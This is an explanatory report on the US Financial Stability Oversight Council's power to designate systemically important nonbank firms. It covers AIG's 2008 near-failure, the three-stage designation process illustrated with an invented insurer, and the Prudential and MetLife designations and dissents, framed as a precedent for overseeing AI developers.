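# Designating Systemically Important Firms: The Financial Stability Oversight Council's Record and What It Suggests for AI Developers

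## Why Congress created the Council and gave it this power

The Financial Stability Oversight Council (the Council) is a committee of US financial regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. Congress created it in July 2010 in the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the 2008 financial crisis. One of the Council's powers is to place a nonbank financial company, one that mainly does financial business but is not a bank holding company, under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The Act calls this decision a determination, but most people call it designation and call the company a systemically important financial institution, or SIFI. The Council designated four companies in 2013 and 2014 and, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*, none in the decade since. This record is relevant to AI because proposals to put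 the developers of the most capable AI models under special oversight would also require a government to choose particular firms and justify the choice.

Designation is meant for systemic risk, the danger that trouble at one firm or in one market will spread until the financial system can no longer lend, insure and move money as usual. Most bankruptcies hurt the firm's owners, staff and creditors. A systemic failure also hurts people who never dealt with the firm, because its creditors fail in turn or because it sells assets quickly and lowers prices for everyone who holds the same assets. Before 2008, few people would have looked for that danger in an insurance company.

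### AIG in 2008

American International Group (AIG) had $1.06 trillion in assets at the end of 2007 and sold property insurance, life insurance, annuities, consumer loans and aircraft leases. In 2008 it lost $99.3 billion. *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2015) traces the company's near-failure to two large bets on American real estate, made in different parts of the group.

AIG's less famous bet was in securities lending. Its life insurers owned large stocks of corporate bonds, which a central AIG subsidiary lent to banks and brokers in exchange for cash, nearly always for a month at a time. A lender of securities normally keeps that cash in safe, short-term investments, since the borrower can return the bond and ask for the money back. By the end of 2007, AIG had instead put 65 percent of it into securities whose value depended directly or indirectly on house prices and mortgage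 defaults. The loans outstanding peaked at $88.4 billion in the third quarter of 2007. The arrangement worked only as long as new borrowers replaced old ones. In the summer of 2008 the rating agencies cut AIG's credit rating and the company announced large losses, and borrowers began to leave, much as uninsured depositors leave a doubtful bank. AIG paid out $5.2 billion on 15 September alone, and it could not raise the cash by selling its mortgage securities at acceptable prices. The programme lost about $21 billion. McDonald and Paulson calculate that without the rescue, which replenished the insurers' capital, eight of the group's eleven largest life insurers would have ended the year with negative regulatory capital (the cushion that state law requires).

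AIG's other bet was in credit default swaps. The seller of a swap, much like an insurer, charges a fee and promises to cover the buyer's loss if a bond defaults. By the end of 2007, AIG had sold swaps on $527 billion of debt. Most did little harm, but swaps on $78 billion of collateralized debt obligations caused trouble. These securities pool many debts, in this case including a substantial share of mortgages. Many of the contracts required AIG to post cash collateral if the pool's market value fell below a threshold that often depended on AIG's own credit rating. AIG could therefore run out of cash before any pool missed a payment. On 12 September 2008, its counterparties were asking for $23.4 billion in collateral. Three days later, all three major rating agencies downgraded AIG, the demands rose to $32.0 billion, and the amount AIG had failed to deliver rose from $4.5 billion to $12.4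 billion.

The next day, the government gave the company an $85 billion loan in return for rights to 79.9 percent of it (InsuranceNewsNet, *A Look Back at the AIG Meltdown*). The Federal Reserve and the Treasury eventually authorized $182.3 billion in aid. Federal Reserve officials told the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, that they wanted to avert a disorderly failure (*Review of Federal Reserve System Financial Assistance to American International Group, Inc*, 2011).

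McDonald and Paulson do not try to settle whether an AIG bankruptcy would have spread to other firms. They note that AIG had $20 billion of commercial paper (short-term corporate borrowing) outstanding, compared with about $5.7 billion at Lehman Brothers, the investment bank whose collapse the same week severely disrupted money market funds. But they also estimate that the firms that had borrowed AIG's bonds would have lost little directly, provided that state insurance law let them keep the bonds. The case for the rescue therefore rested heavily on indirect effects. These are the hardest to prove in advance, which is also a problem for anyone who wants to designate a company before it fails.

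Supervision of AIG was split between state regulators, who oversaw its insurance subsidiaries but were barred by deregulation from regulating the swaps, and the federal Office of Thrift Supervision, an agency for savings banks, which oversaw the group. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official inquiry into the crisis, called that office a weak regulator and listed AIG's success in choosing it as one cause of the company's failure. The Federal Reserve, which had to provide the rescue money, had no supervisory role over the group. According to GAO, Federal Reserve officials said they became acutely aware of AIG's condition only in September 2008, although warning signs had begun to appear a year earlier.

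Hester Peirce, a scholar of financial regulation who later became a securities regulator, argues in *Securities Lending and the Untold Story in the Collapse of AIG* that the lending losses undercut the idea that more oversight of companies like AIG will prevent crises. She has a point, since the losses fell on life insurers that already had regulators. But a non-insurance subsidiary ran the lending programme for all of them, and each state was responsible only for the companies within its borders. The episode is therefore better evidence for having someone look at a group as a whole than for more regulation in general. Congress also concluded that regulators needed a broader view. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) attributes the Council's creation to the view that gaps and silos among federal regulators had kept them from responding to the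 build-up of risk.

### Members and staff

The Council has ten voting members and five nonvoting ones. The founding provision, the U.S. Code's *Financial Stability Oversight Council established*, gives each voting member one vote. Nine of the ten run federal bodies:

- the Treasury, whose Secretary takes the chair
- the Federal Reserve
- the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks
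- the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau
- the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)
- the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation
- the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC)
- the Federal Housing Finance Agency
- the National Credit Union Administration

The President appoints the tenth voting member, an independent member with insurance expertise. The nonvoting members are the directors of two Treasury offices, the Office of Financial Research and the Federal Insurance Office, and three state officials, one each for insurance, banking and securities. No independent insurance member appears on the attendance lists for the two most recent meetings with published accounts, in July and September 2026 (U.S. Treasury, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on July 15, 2026*, 2026; Newsroom America, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience*,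 2026).

Most of the voting members are presidential appointees who also run their own agencies, so a new administration can change the Council's direction fairly quickly. The permanent staff is tiny for a financial regulator. FSOC's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report* shows the equivalent of 14 full-time employees in fiscal year 2021, 36 in 2024 and 30 in 2026. They are funded by assessments on certain large bank holding companies and nonbank financial companies, not by congressional appropriations. At the September meeting, the Council approved a budget of about $9.3 million for fiscal year 2027.

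A committee of officials from the member agencies is supposed to support the Council's work on designations, and its charter calls for quarterly meetings. The committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, according to *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) by CIGFO, a council of inspectors general that audits the regulators. The Council explained that nobody had selected a company for designation. The auditors accepted this because other committees were monitoring risks in the meantime, and they suggested amending the charter.

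### Purposes

The Act gives the Council three purposes, which the Council lists in its March 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026). It must identify risks to US financial stability, respond to emerging threats to that stability, and promote market discipline by ending the expectation that the government will shield a company's shareholders, creditors and counterparties from losses. The first purpose includes risks from outside the financial services marketplace, although the Council can designate only nonbank financial companies.

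If investors believe that the government would never let a company fail, they lend to it cheaply. The company then outcompetes smaller and safer rivals and grows, which makes a bailout even more likely. Amias Gerety, the Council's first staff member, told a House subcommittee that strict standards on such a company raise its funding costs and so offset part of this unearned advantage (Gerety (2024), in *Testimony of Amias Gerety*). At the same hearing, Jeffrey Dinwoodie, a lawyer who had worked at the Treasury and the SEC, raised the opposite possibility, that investors may read designation itself as an implicit government guarantee (Dinwoodie (2024), in *Written Statement of Jeffrey T. Dinwoodie*). Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on how demanding the standards are and whether anyone believes the government would let a designated company fail.

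### The Council's tools, from weakest to strongest

Monitoring is the mildest of the Council's powers. The Council gathers information from its members, can ask the Office of Financial Research for data and can require financial companies to submit reports. Its staff present a quarterly review of the financial system. The July 2026 review covered supply chains, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on labour and capital markets.

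The Council must also send Congress an annual report that recommends ways to make US financial markets more stable and competitive. The recommendations are not binding, but the report puts some pressure on the Council's members because each must attest to its account of the risks and remedies. Gerety recalls that this requirement did more than the staff's analysis to make agency heads engage with the text.

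Under section 120 of the Act, the Council can go further and formally recommend that a regulator apply new or stricter standards to a financial activity, whichever firms carry it out. The recommendation is not binding, but it is public, and the U.S. Code requires the Council to report to Congress whether the regulator implemented it, which puts pressure on the regulator to act. If an activity has no primary regulator, the Council must recommend legislation instead, so a risk that falls between agencies, as AIG's swaps did, goes back to Congress.

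The two strongest tools have direct legal effect. One is the power, under Title VIII of the Act, to designate financial market utilities, the shared systems that financial institutions use to transfer, clear and settle payments and trades. Designation brings stricter risk-management standards and closer examination by the Federal Reserve, the SEC or the CFTC. In July 2012 the Council designated eight utilities, including the Depository Trust Company and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, and all eight were still designated in January 2024. Dinwoodie remarks that people commonly overlook this power, while the power to designate firms has had a controversial history.

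Under section 113, the Council may designate a nonbank financial company, by a two-thirds vote that includes the chair, if the company's distress or its activities could threaten US financial stability. The Federal Reserve then supervises the company and holds it to prudential standards, which are requirements on its financial soundness. Designation applies to everything the company does, whereas section 120 applies to a particular practice at all the firms that engage in it.

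### Rules, guidance and court review

The statute states the test for designation in a single sentence, and the Council has had to supply the details. It has done so in two kinds of document, both dating from April 2012. The first is a rule that covers the procedure for designations. A rule that an agency adopts under authority from Congress has the force of law. It binds both companies and the agency until the agency amends it, normally by publishing a proposal and considering public comments.

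The second is interpretive guidance, which sits in an appendix to the rule. Guidance is an agency's published account of how it interprets a statute and expects to use its discretion. It imposes no legal duty on companies and cannot override the statute. It is also easier to change, so arguments over designation since 2012 have largely been about the appendix. The Council needed no new act of Congress to replace the guidance in 2019 and 2023, or to propose another revision in 2026. That revision would replace the whole appendix but leave the rule unchanged, according to the Federal Register notice.

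A company that objects to its designation can go to court, where a judge decides whether the decision was "arbitrary and capricious". This standard comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. The judge must uphold a reasoned decision even if another choice looks better. The agency loses if it ignored an important part of the problem, relied on factors that Congress did not intend, or gave an explanation that does not fit the evidence. It can also lose by departing from its own earlier position without saying why. An agency's guidance therefore constrains it indirectly, as the Council's did when MetLife sued.

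### Timeline

- 21 July 2010: The Dodd-Frank Act establishes the Council.
- 11 April 2012: The Council issues its rule on designations and the first interpretive guidance.
- July 2012: It designates eight financial market utilities under Title VIII.
- 2013–2014: It designates AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife under section 113.
- 4 February 2015: It adopts supplemental procedures for designations.
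- March 2016: A federal district court rescinds MetLife's designation.
- 2016, 2017 and 2018: The Council rescinds the designations of GE Capital, AIG and Prudential, in that order.
- December 2019: New interpretive guidance replaces the 2012 text.
- November 2023: The Council replaces the 2019 guidance.
- 25 March 2026: It approves a proposal to replace the 2023 guidance, with comments due by 14 May.
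- 15 July 2026: Staff brief the Council on the comments, and U.S. Treasury announces that work toward final guidance will continue.
- 29 September 2026: The Council meets again; the account that Newsroom America carried lists no vote on the guidance.

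## How a firm is selected and designated

The Financial Stability Oversight Council made all four designations under the procedure in its *Authority To Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2012), which contains the rule and the first interpretive guidance. The procedure implements section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which appears in the US Code as *Authority to require supervision and regulation of certain nonbank financial companies* (2011).

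### Which companies are eligible

A company counts as a nonbank financial company if at least 85 percent of its consolidated annual revenue comes from financial activities or at least 85 percent of its consolidated assets relate to them. Revenue and assets from owning an insured bank count as financial. A retailer that earns 30 percent of its revenue from store credit cards and holds 40 percent of its assets in card loans is not eligible for designation, however much it lends. Its lending subsidiary might be, because the Council expected to designate individual legal entities, not necessarily whole groups. Foreign companies are also eligible. The Act excludes bank holding companies, as well as registered securities exchanges and clearing agencies.

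Section 113(c) covers companies that arrange their business to stay outside the Act. The Council can put such a company's financial activities under Federal Reserve supervision only if it finds that they "would" threaten financial stability. The ordinary test requires only that a company "could" do so. The Federal Reserve cannot supervise the company's other activities.

### The legal test

The Council can designate a company under either of two standards. Under the distress standard, it asks whether the company's material financial distress could threaten US financial stability. Under the activities standard, it asks whether the "nature, scope, size, scale, concentration, interconnectedness, or mix" of the company's activities could threaten that stability, even if the company is healthy. For example, a profitable firm that decided to stop providing a service that markets depend on might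 meet the activities standard.

The 2012 guidance defines material financial distress as imminent danger of insolvency or default. It defines a threat to financial stability as an impairment of financial intermediation (the channelling of money from savers to borrowers) or of financial markets, severe enough to do significant damage to the wider economy. Some commenters wanted numbers attached to these definitions, and two wanted a deliberately high bar, but the Council made no changes.

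For a US company, the Act lists ten considerations that the Council must take into account:

- leverage, or how far the company relies on borrowed money
- exposures that do not appear on its balance sheet
- its dealings with other significant financial companies
- its importance as a source of credit for households, businesses and state and local governments, and of liquidity for the financial system
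- its importance as a source of credit for low-income, minority or underserved communities
- how far it manages assets for others instead of owning them, and how widely the ownership is spread
- the nature, scope, size, scale, concentration, interconnectedness and mix of its activities
- how far financial regulators already oversee it
- the amount and nature of its financial assets
- the amount and types of its liabilities, including its reliance on short-term funding

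An eleventh item covers "any other risk-related factors that the Council deems appropriate". The Act assigns no weights to the factors, so two members could agree on every fact about a company and still vote differently. The list also leaves out the cost of designation. When commenters asked the Council to compare costs and benefits before designating any firm, it declined, saying that cost was not a statutory consideration.

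A designation requires the votes of two-thirds of the voting members then serving, including the Treasury Secretary, who chairs the council. With all ten seats filled, that means seven votes. The Secretary can therefore block any designation alone. The members vote twice, first on a proposed designation and then on a final one, and they cannot delegate the decision.

### Stage 1: six numbers

The Council first screened companies using only public data and data that regulators already held. A company moved to stage 2 if it had at least $50 billion in assets and met at least one of five other thresholds. The table shows how all six thresholds apply to Calder Life, an invented insurer with $180 billion in assets and $10 billion in equity.

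| Measure | Threshold | Calder Life | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total consolidated assets | $50 billion | $180 billion | Yes |
| Credit default swaps that pay out if the company defaults (gross face value) | $30 billion | $6 billion | No |
| Derivative liabilities (the value of contracts on which the company is losing) | $3.5 billion | $2.1 billion | No |
| Total debt outstanding | $20 billion | $24 billion | Yes |
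| Leverage (assets to equity) | 15 to 1 | 14 to 1 | No |
| Short-term debt (debt due in under 12 months, as a share of assets) | 10 percent | 9.3 percent | No |

The two ratios leave out "separate accounts", assets that an insurer holds for particular customers and that its general creditors cannot claim. Calder has $40 billion of these, so its leverage is $140 billion divided by $10 billion, or 14 to 1. If the Council had counted them, the ratio would have been 18 to 1 and Calder would have met that threshold too.

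Calder goes to stage 2 because it has $24 billion of debt, made up of $9 billion in long-term bonds, $2 billion in surplus notes (a form of borrowing by insurers), $1 billion in commercial paper and $12 billion owed to firms that have borrowed its securities. Without the securities lending, it would owe $12 billion and would not go to stage 2. Counting securities lending as debt also matters for real insurers. At its peak, AIG's lending programme would have been more than four times the debt threshold.

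The $50 billion figure matched the size at which the Act then imposed stricter standards on bank holding companies. To set several of the other thresholds, the Council looked at how large financial companies were distributed on each measure and then checked the result against the 2008 crisis. The debt threshold would have caught the investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers and the mortgage lender Countrywide. The leverage threshold would have caught those three and IndyMac, another mortgage lender, and the short-term debt threshold would have caught Bear Stearns and Lehman. Some commenters objected that history was not enough to justify the numbers. A back-test like this can show that a filter would have caught known failures, but not how many harmless companies it would also catch. The Council estimated that fewer than 50 companies met the thresholds, a manageable number to examine.

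The Council kept the right to review any nonbank financial company, even one below the thresholds, partly because it had little data on hedge funds and private equity firms. It planned to reapply the thresholds every quarter and to review their dollar amounts at least every five years, but it refused to index those amounts to inflation.

### Stage 2: six categories

In stage 2 the Council examined each company individually, still using mostly existing sources. It sorted the statutory considerations into six categories, shown here with further invented facts about Calder.

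| Category | What the Council looked at | Calder Life |
|---|---|---|
| Size | The amount of financial services the company provides | $180 billion in assets |
| Interconnectedness | Its links with other financial firms | $24 billion in debt and $2.1 billion in derivative liabilities |
| Substitutability | Whether others could provide the same services in time, at a similar price and quantity | 4 percent of life insurance, but 30 percent of the annuities that employers buy to take over their pension promises |
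| Leverage | Its exposure or risk relative to its equity | 14 to 1 |
| Liquidity risk and maturity mismatch | Whether it could meet short-term demands for cash, and whether its debts fall due before its assets | $13 billion of debt due within a year, $30 billion of policies that customers can cash in at any time, and $8 billion in cash and Treasury securities |
| Existing regulatory scrutiny | How far, and how consistently, others supervise it | State regulators for each insurer, nobody for the group |

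Size, interconnectedness and substitutability indicate how much harm a company's distress would do, while leverage, liquidity risk and regulatory scrutiny indicate how likely distress is. The distress standard, however, can be read as requiring the Council to assume distress and assess only the resulting harm. Whether the Council also had to assess the likelihood of distress became a central dispute in the MetLife case.

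According to GAO's 2014 review of the process, the Council had started stage 2 reviews of 14 companies by September 2014. It had designated three, dropped five, proposed to designate one and was still reviewing four. The remaining company had fallen below the stage 1 thresholds during its review. Council staff told GAO that they could have handled more reviews, but each one took a lot of time from the agency heads and their deputies.

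Teams of about six to ten people, mostly part-time volunteers from the member agencies, conducted the reviews. The Federal Reserve supplied the most staff, an estimated 25 in 2014. Officials at two of the four companies that reached stage 3 told GAO that some analysts had limited expertise in their industry.

### Stage 3: how distress would spread

Stage 3 began with a formal notice and requests for confidential information, usually through the Office of Financial Research. The Council then considered how easily the company could go through bankruptcy without disrupting markets, and traced the harm its distress could cause through three transmission channels: exposure, asset liquidation, and loss of a critical function or service. It assumed that the company would get into trouble while the economy was weak and other financial firms were under stress. That assumption increases the estimated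 harm through every channel, but it is reasonable, since large financial companies often get into trouble together.

**Exposure.** The Council asks whether the company's creditors, trading partners and investors would lose enough to be in serious trouble themselves. Suppose the bank with the largest claim on Calder has $60 billion in capital and would lose $1.5 billion. It could survive that loss, which is 2.5 percent of its capital. The answer would be different if a dozen smaller firms had each lent Calder the equivalent of half their capital. The total a company owes is therefore only a starting point. Calder also owes its policyholders about $104 billion, and the Council would have to consider how much of that could be covered by the state funds that protect policyholders.

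**Asset liquidation** does harm when a firm sells assets quickly and pushes down prices for everyone who holds similar ones. After a downgrade, the firms that borrowed Calder's securities return them and ask for their $12 billion back, and investors refuse to renew the $1 billion of commercial paper. Customers cash in $10 billion of the $30 billion in policies they can surrender. Calder now needs $23 billion and has $8 billion in cash and Treasury securities, so it must quickly sell $15 billion of corporate bonds. If the sale lowers the price of such bonds by 4 percent, and other insurers hold $600 billion of them, those insurers lose $24 billion on paper.

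The result depends heavily on guesses about how customers will behave. If they cash in only a tenth of those policies, Calder has to sell $8 billion of bonds instead of $15 billion. The guidance didn't specify what withdrawal rate or price fall to assume, or how large a loss would count as a threat.

**Critical function or service.** Calder's share of ordinary life insurance is too small to matter, but it sells 30 percent of pension annuities. If its rivals could take over that business within months at similar prices, Calder's failure would do little harm through this channel. The Council would be more concerned if the rivals held the same kinds of bonds as Calder, because they would then be likely to run short of capital at the same time.

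If the Council wanted to designate Calder, it would probably base its case on asset liquidation. GAO found that the first three designations relied mainly on exposure and asset liquidation, and that even the Council's confidential papers did not explain precisely how it decided a characteristic was large enough to meet the legal standard.

### Notice, hearing and court

The company has at least 30 days after the first notice to argue in writing that it should not be designated. The Council must consult the company's main regulator before a final decision but does not need the regulator's agreement. The Council has 180 days to propose a designation after telling the company that the evidence is complete. If it misses that deadline, it must start again with a new notice.

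The Council gives the company a written explanation of a proposed designation. The company then has 30 days to request a hearing, and the Council must schedule one within 30 days of the request. The hearing is private, and the Council alone decides whether to hear oral argument or accept only written material. The Council must make a final decision within 60 days after the hearing, so the process can take about four months from the proposal. If the company does not request a hearing, the Council decides within 10 days.

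The Council does not name the company before the final decision, because investors might misread news of a review. It tries to notify the company at least one business day before the public announcement. The Council must also state the basis for its final decision in writing, which a court can then review.

The company can sue within 30 days, in Washington, D.C., or in the federal district where it has its home office. Section 113 limits the judge to deciding whether the designation was arbitrary and capricious. The judge must either dismiss the case or order the Council to rescind the designation, and cannot substitute milder requirements.

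The Council must review each designation at least once a year and rescind it if the company no longer meets the legal standard. The company can submit evidence, and the review focuses on what has changed. Rescission takes the same two-thirds vote as designation, and the chair must be in the majority. With ten members serving, four of them, or the chair alone, can therefore keep a company designated.

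### The emergency power

Section 113(f) allows the Council to waive or change the notice and hearing steps if that is necessary or appropriate to prevent or reduce a threat to financial stability. This also takes a two-thirds vote that includes the chair. The Council must tell the company within 24 hours. The company then has 10 days to ask for a hearing on the waiver, which the Council must schedule within 15 days. The Council must decide within 30 days of the hearing. Even with a waiver, the company must still be eligible and meet one of the two legal standards.

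The ordinary designation procedure is far too slow for a run like the one on AIG in September 2008. Even an emergency designation would have done little for the company, because it would have brought a new supervisor but not the cash AIG needed. Emergency designation would be more useful against a danger that regulators noticed some weeks ahead.

### Complaints and the 2015 changes

Before the Council adopted the 2012 rule, companies had asked to be told when a stage 2 review began and to be allowed to submit information during it. The Council replied that stage 2 was preliminary and that stage 3 gave them enough opportunity to take part, though it left open the possibility of changing its position with experience.

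Three of the four companies that had reached stage 3 told GAO that they were generally satisfied with their contact with staff once reviews were under way. One had 20 meetings or calls with staff in 12 months and made more than 200 data submissions. But companies did not know how the Council had used their information, and they were unsure whether they could meet the people who would vote. The Council had an unwritten practice that agency heads did not meet a company during stage 3, but officials at two companies reported that one agency head had regularly attended their meetings.

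GAO's other criticisms were about accountability. The Council kept no central record of when each step began or which staff worked on each company, and it could not give GAO complete dates for 2012. Its public explanations of the first three designations were 12 to 14 pages each, while the confidential versions were about 140 to 190. Some of the omitted material was trade secrets, but some came from academic studies and companies' own published accounts. Treasury officials answered that releasing only the public material could mislead readers about the whole case. That is a fair reason for care, but it does not explain why the Council could not publish a fuller account and mark what it had withheld.

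GAO also pointed out that the Council had evaluated companies only under the distress standard. It warned that the Council could miss a financially sound company whose activities were dangerous, and recommended procedures for using both standards.

GAO found that the Council had followed its own published steps in the eight reviews it examined, and called the process partly systematic and transparent. It did not assess the quality of the Council's analysis. Senator Mike Crapo, who had requested the GAO review, summarized it more harshly, saying in *Senate Hearing 114-113* that it had found a process without transparency, accountability or a consistent methodology.

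On 4 February 2015, the Council adopted supplemental procedures that gave companies earlier notice and a better chance to take part but kept the three-stage analysis, according to Banking and Finance Law Daily (2015). A company that learned of the Council's concerns sooner could change or drop its riskiest business and perhaps avoid designation. Calder, for example, could shrink its securities lending before the Council had spent months on its case. This opportunity was an early form of what the Council later called an off-ramp. In June 2015, the Council also published staff guidance on how it calculated the stage 1 thresholds (Financial Stability Oversight Council, *Interpretive Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations*).

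These changes addressed complaints about notice and participation better than complaints about the Council's reasoning. According to a law firm's account on JD Supra, the meetings that preceded the changes covered fairness, timing, access to the record, consultation with other regulators and annual reviews, but not the quality of the Council's deliberations. The changes also came too late to help AIG, GE Capital, Prudential or MetLife avoid designation, and MetLife had already taken its objections to court.

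## Which firms the Council designated and which it passed over

The four companies the Council designated were three insurers and the finance arm of General Electric. In each case the Council relied on the distress standard and did not claim that the company was in trouble.

| Company | Final vote | Size | Channels that carried the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | 8 July 2013, unanimous | $99 billion in equity (end of 2012) | Exposure and asset liquidation, with some weight on commercial insurance as a critical service |
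| GE Capital | 8 July 2013, 9 to 0, one recusal | $482 billion in assets (March 2015) | Exposure and asset liquidation |
| Prudential | 19 September 2013, 7 to 2, one recusal | $706 billion in assets (June 2013) | Exposure and asset liquidation |
| MetLife | 18 December 2014, 9 to 1 | $909 billion in assets (September 2014) | Exposure and asset liquidation |

### AIG and GE Capital

AIG had needed a rescue less than five years earlier, but it had since shrunk, as Treasury & Risk noted in *Once-Feared Dodd-Frank's Watchdog Is in Retreat* (2018). The Council acknowledged in its *Basis of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Final Determination* (2013) that AIG had simplified its business and reduced its leverage. The Council based its case more on AIG's ordinary life insurance and annuities than on the swaps that had nearly ruined the company.

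AIG had more than 18 million life insurance and retirement customers in the United States, and many of them could withdraw cash with little or no penalty. If they lost confidence in AIG and withdrew their money, the company would have to sell large amounts of corporate bonds and asset-backed securities. Customers of other insurers might also lose confidence. The Council added that many financial firms had claims on AIG, which had $48.5 billion of debt. AIG also sold commercial insurance to 98 percent of the Fortune 500, and the Council doubted that rivals could quickly replace its more specialized policies.

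GE Capital was more like a bank without depositors. According to A&O Shearman's *US FSOC Votes to Rescind Designation of GE Capital as SIFI*, the Council's main concerns included the company's leading position in several funding markets and its reliance on short-term wholesale funding, which is money from professional investors who can soon ask for it back. GE Capital still had about $482 billion in assets in March 2015, according to a Federal Reserve order in the Federal Register (2015).

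Neither AIG nor GE Capital asked for a hearing. FSOC's *Resolution Approving Final Determination Regarding American International Group, Inc* (2013) records a unanimous vote on AIG and a nine-to-none vote on GE Capital, from which the chair of the SEC recused herself.

### Prudential

Carrier Management (2013) reported that Prudential was larger than either company and, unlike AIG, had not taken rescue money in the crisis. Prudential was the first company to contest a proposed designation.

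FSOC's *Notice and Explanation of the Basis* (2018) summarizes the Council's 2013 reasoning on Prudential. The Council argued that although each trading partner's or creditor's claims on Prudential might be small compared with its capital, the claims were large enough in total to add to the losses of big, heavily indebted financial firms and to disrupt important markets. It also expected that if Prudential were in distress, customers would withdraw money from life insurance and annuities in a wave, counterparties would demand collateral, and lenders would refuse to renew their loans, forcing Prudential to sell assets at fire-sale prices. The Council did not rely on the third channel, because Prudential's markets were competitive and its share of them did not look large enough.

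The Council held written and oral hearings and then confirmed the designation by seven votes to two. The SEC chair again recused herself. Confirmation required at least seven votes, so one fewer vote in favor would have blocked it.

### The dissents

FSOC's *Resolution Approving Final Determination Regarding Prudential Financial, Inc* (2013) includes both dissenting opinions, by Roy Woodall and Edward DeMarco. Woodall, a former Kentucky insurance regulator, held the Council's seat for an independent insurance expert, and DeMarco was acting director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency. They agreed on much, but Woodall rejected the Council's finding of a threat, while DeMarco mostly objected to the Council's response to it.

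Woodall objected mainly to the Council's assumption of a run by policyholders. He accepted that life insurers had suffered runs before, but he found no evidence for one so large and fast. The Council's scenario required millions of policyholders to cash in at about the same time and all of Prudential's insurance subsidiaries to fail together. He thought this could happen only after a catastrophe that killed great numbers of people, which would hurt every life insurer and the whole economy anyway.

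The Council had, in his view, treated policyholders too much like bank depositors. A depositor loses almost nothing by leaving a bank that might fail. But a 60-year-old who cashes in a $500,000 life insurance policy for $80,000 gives up the death benefit, may owe a penalty and taxes, and, if in poor health, may not be able to buy another policy. John Huff, the nonvoting member for state insurance regulators, similarly argued in his own dissent that people compare the cash on offer with the benefit they bought the policy for.

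Woodall also thought that the authorities could stop a run. Prudential's contracts allowed it to delay some payments, and state regulators, the SEC and Japan's financial regulator could all suspend withdrawals. The Council noted that no insurer of Prudential's size had ever failed, and treated this as a reason to doubt that the state system could cope. Woodall replied that the lack of failures was largely due to state supervision.

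He was just as critical of the argument about exposure. The Council had not identified any firm that losses on Prudential would seriously weaken. He wrote that if it could add up small losses until the total looked large, any company above a certain size would be a threat, even though the Council had said that size alone was not the test. The Council had also offered no data or model linking Prudential's distress to severe damage to the economy.

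The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, put Prudential on its own list of systemically important insurers on 18 July 2013, before the company's hearing at the Council. This added to Woodall's unease. It appeared to him that US authorities had agreed to the listing, and he worried that a vote against designation would now look like a failure by the United States to honour an international commitment.

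DeMarco conceded more, accepting that Prudential's distress could threaten financial stability in certain circumstances, which comes close to conceding the statutory test. But the Act says the Council "may" designate a company that meets the test, and DeMarco wanted to keep Prudential in stage 2 and go on studying it. No large financial institution had more than a trivial part of its equity at stake in Prudential, and withdrawals from insurers had stayed contained even at the height of the crisis. He preferred to use the Council's power to recommend new standards for risky products across the industry, and he worried about putting one insurer under different capital rules from its competitors. Prudential had also offered to take further steps, such as preparing a plan for its own orderly failure.

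### The majority's reply

The majority did not answer the dissents separately, but its published explanations address most of their points. On state regulation, it agreed that suspending withdrawals could slow a run at one company, but feared that this would alarm customers of other insurers, who might try to withdraw their money before their own insurer suspended withdrawals too. It also doubted that state guaranty funds, which protect policyholders and recover the cost from other insurers, could handle the failure of a very large company. Such a failure might exhaust the funds or weaken the insurers that had to pay.

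Woodall thought it equally plausible that a suspension would reassure people, and Huff complained that the Council had given no evidence for its fear. Neither effect is easy to test, because no large US life insurer had failed in the way the Council imagined. But the dissenters had better evidence about how ordinary policyholders behave, since they could at least point to what customers did in 2008.

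The Council replied more generally that it did not have to show that a disaster was likely. *Basis for the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Final Determination Regarding MetLife, Inc* (2014) explains that crises are hard to predict, so the Council considered a range of outcomes instead of one worst case. In some of them MetLife's distress would do no great harm, but in others it could threaten financial stability. Jonathan Macey (2015), a law professor, told a House subcommittee that this approach contradicted a basic principle of risk regulation, because the Council had refused to ask whether its scenarios were even remotely likely.

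The Council was right not to dismiss a danger merely because it had never happened, since few people had expected AIG's collapse. But a test based only on whether harm is possible does little to distinguish one very large company from another. Without estimating how likely the harm was, the Council could not easily explain why Prudential's risks justified designation and another insurer's did not.

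### MetLife

MetLife had more than a year to argue its case. The Council notified it in July 2013, and Council staff met the company's representatives 12 times between September 2013 and September 2014. MetLife submitted over 21,000 pages. The Council proposed designation on 4 September 2014, heard MetLife in person on 3 November and voted on 18 December.

The Council again cited policyholders who could cash in their policies, but its argument about professional investors was more concrete. MetLife owed about $52 billion under funding agreements, a form of borrowing by insurers. It often issued them to a special company, which sold notes to investors to raise the money. MetLife also held about $30 billion in cash from firms that had borrowed its securities, and $8 billion of that could fall due within one business day. Like AIG before the crisis, it had invested such cash in securities that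 could be harder to sell than the ones it had lent.

At the beginning of 2013, money market funds held more than half of MetLife's short-term notes backed by funding agreements. The Council calculated that if MetLife defaulted on its funding agreement notes, up to 65 of these funds could "break the buck", meaning their shares would fall below their usual value of one dollar. Woodall had found this kind of specific harm missing in the Prudential case. The estimate is an upper limit and assumes a default, but professional investors have fewer reasons to keep their money with a firm than people with life insurance do.

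The Council also noted that during the crisis MetLife's bank had used one Federal Reserve lending programme 19 times, taking $17.6 billion in 28-day loans and $1.3 billion in 84-day loans. These totals add up successive loans, so they are not what the bank owed at any one time. MetLife was then a bank holding company and could use facilities meant for banks, and it also raised money from private investors. The record showed that MetLife had found official funding useful, but not that it would have failed without it.

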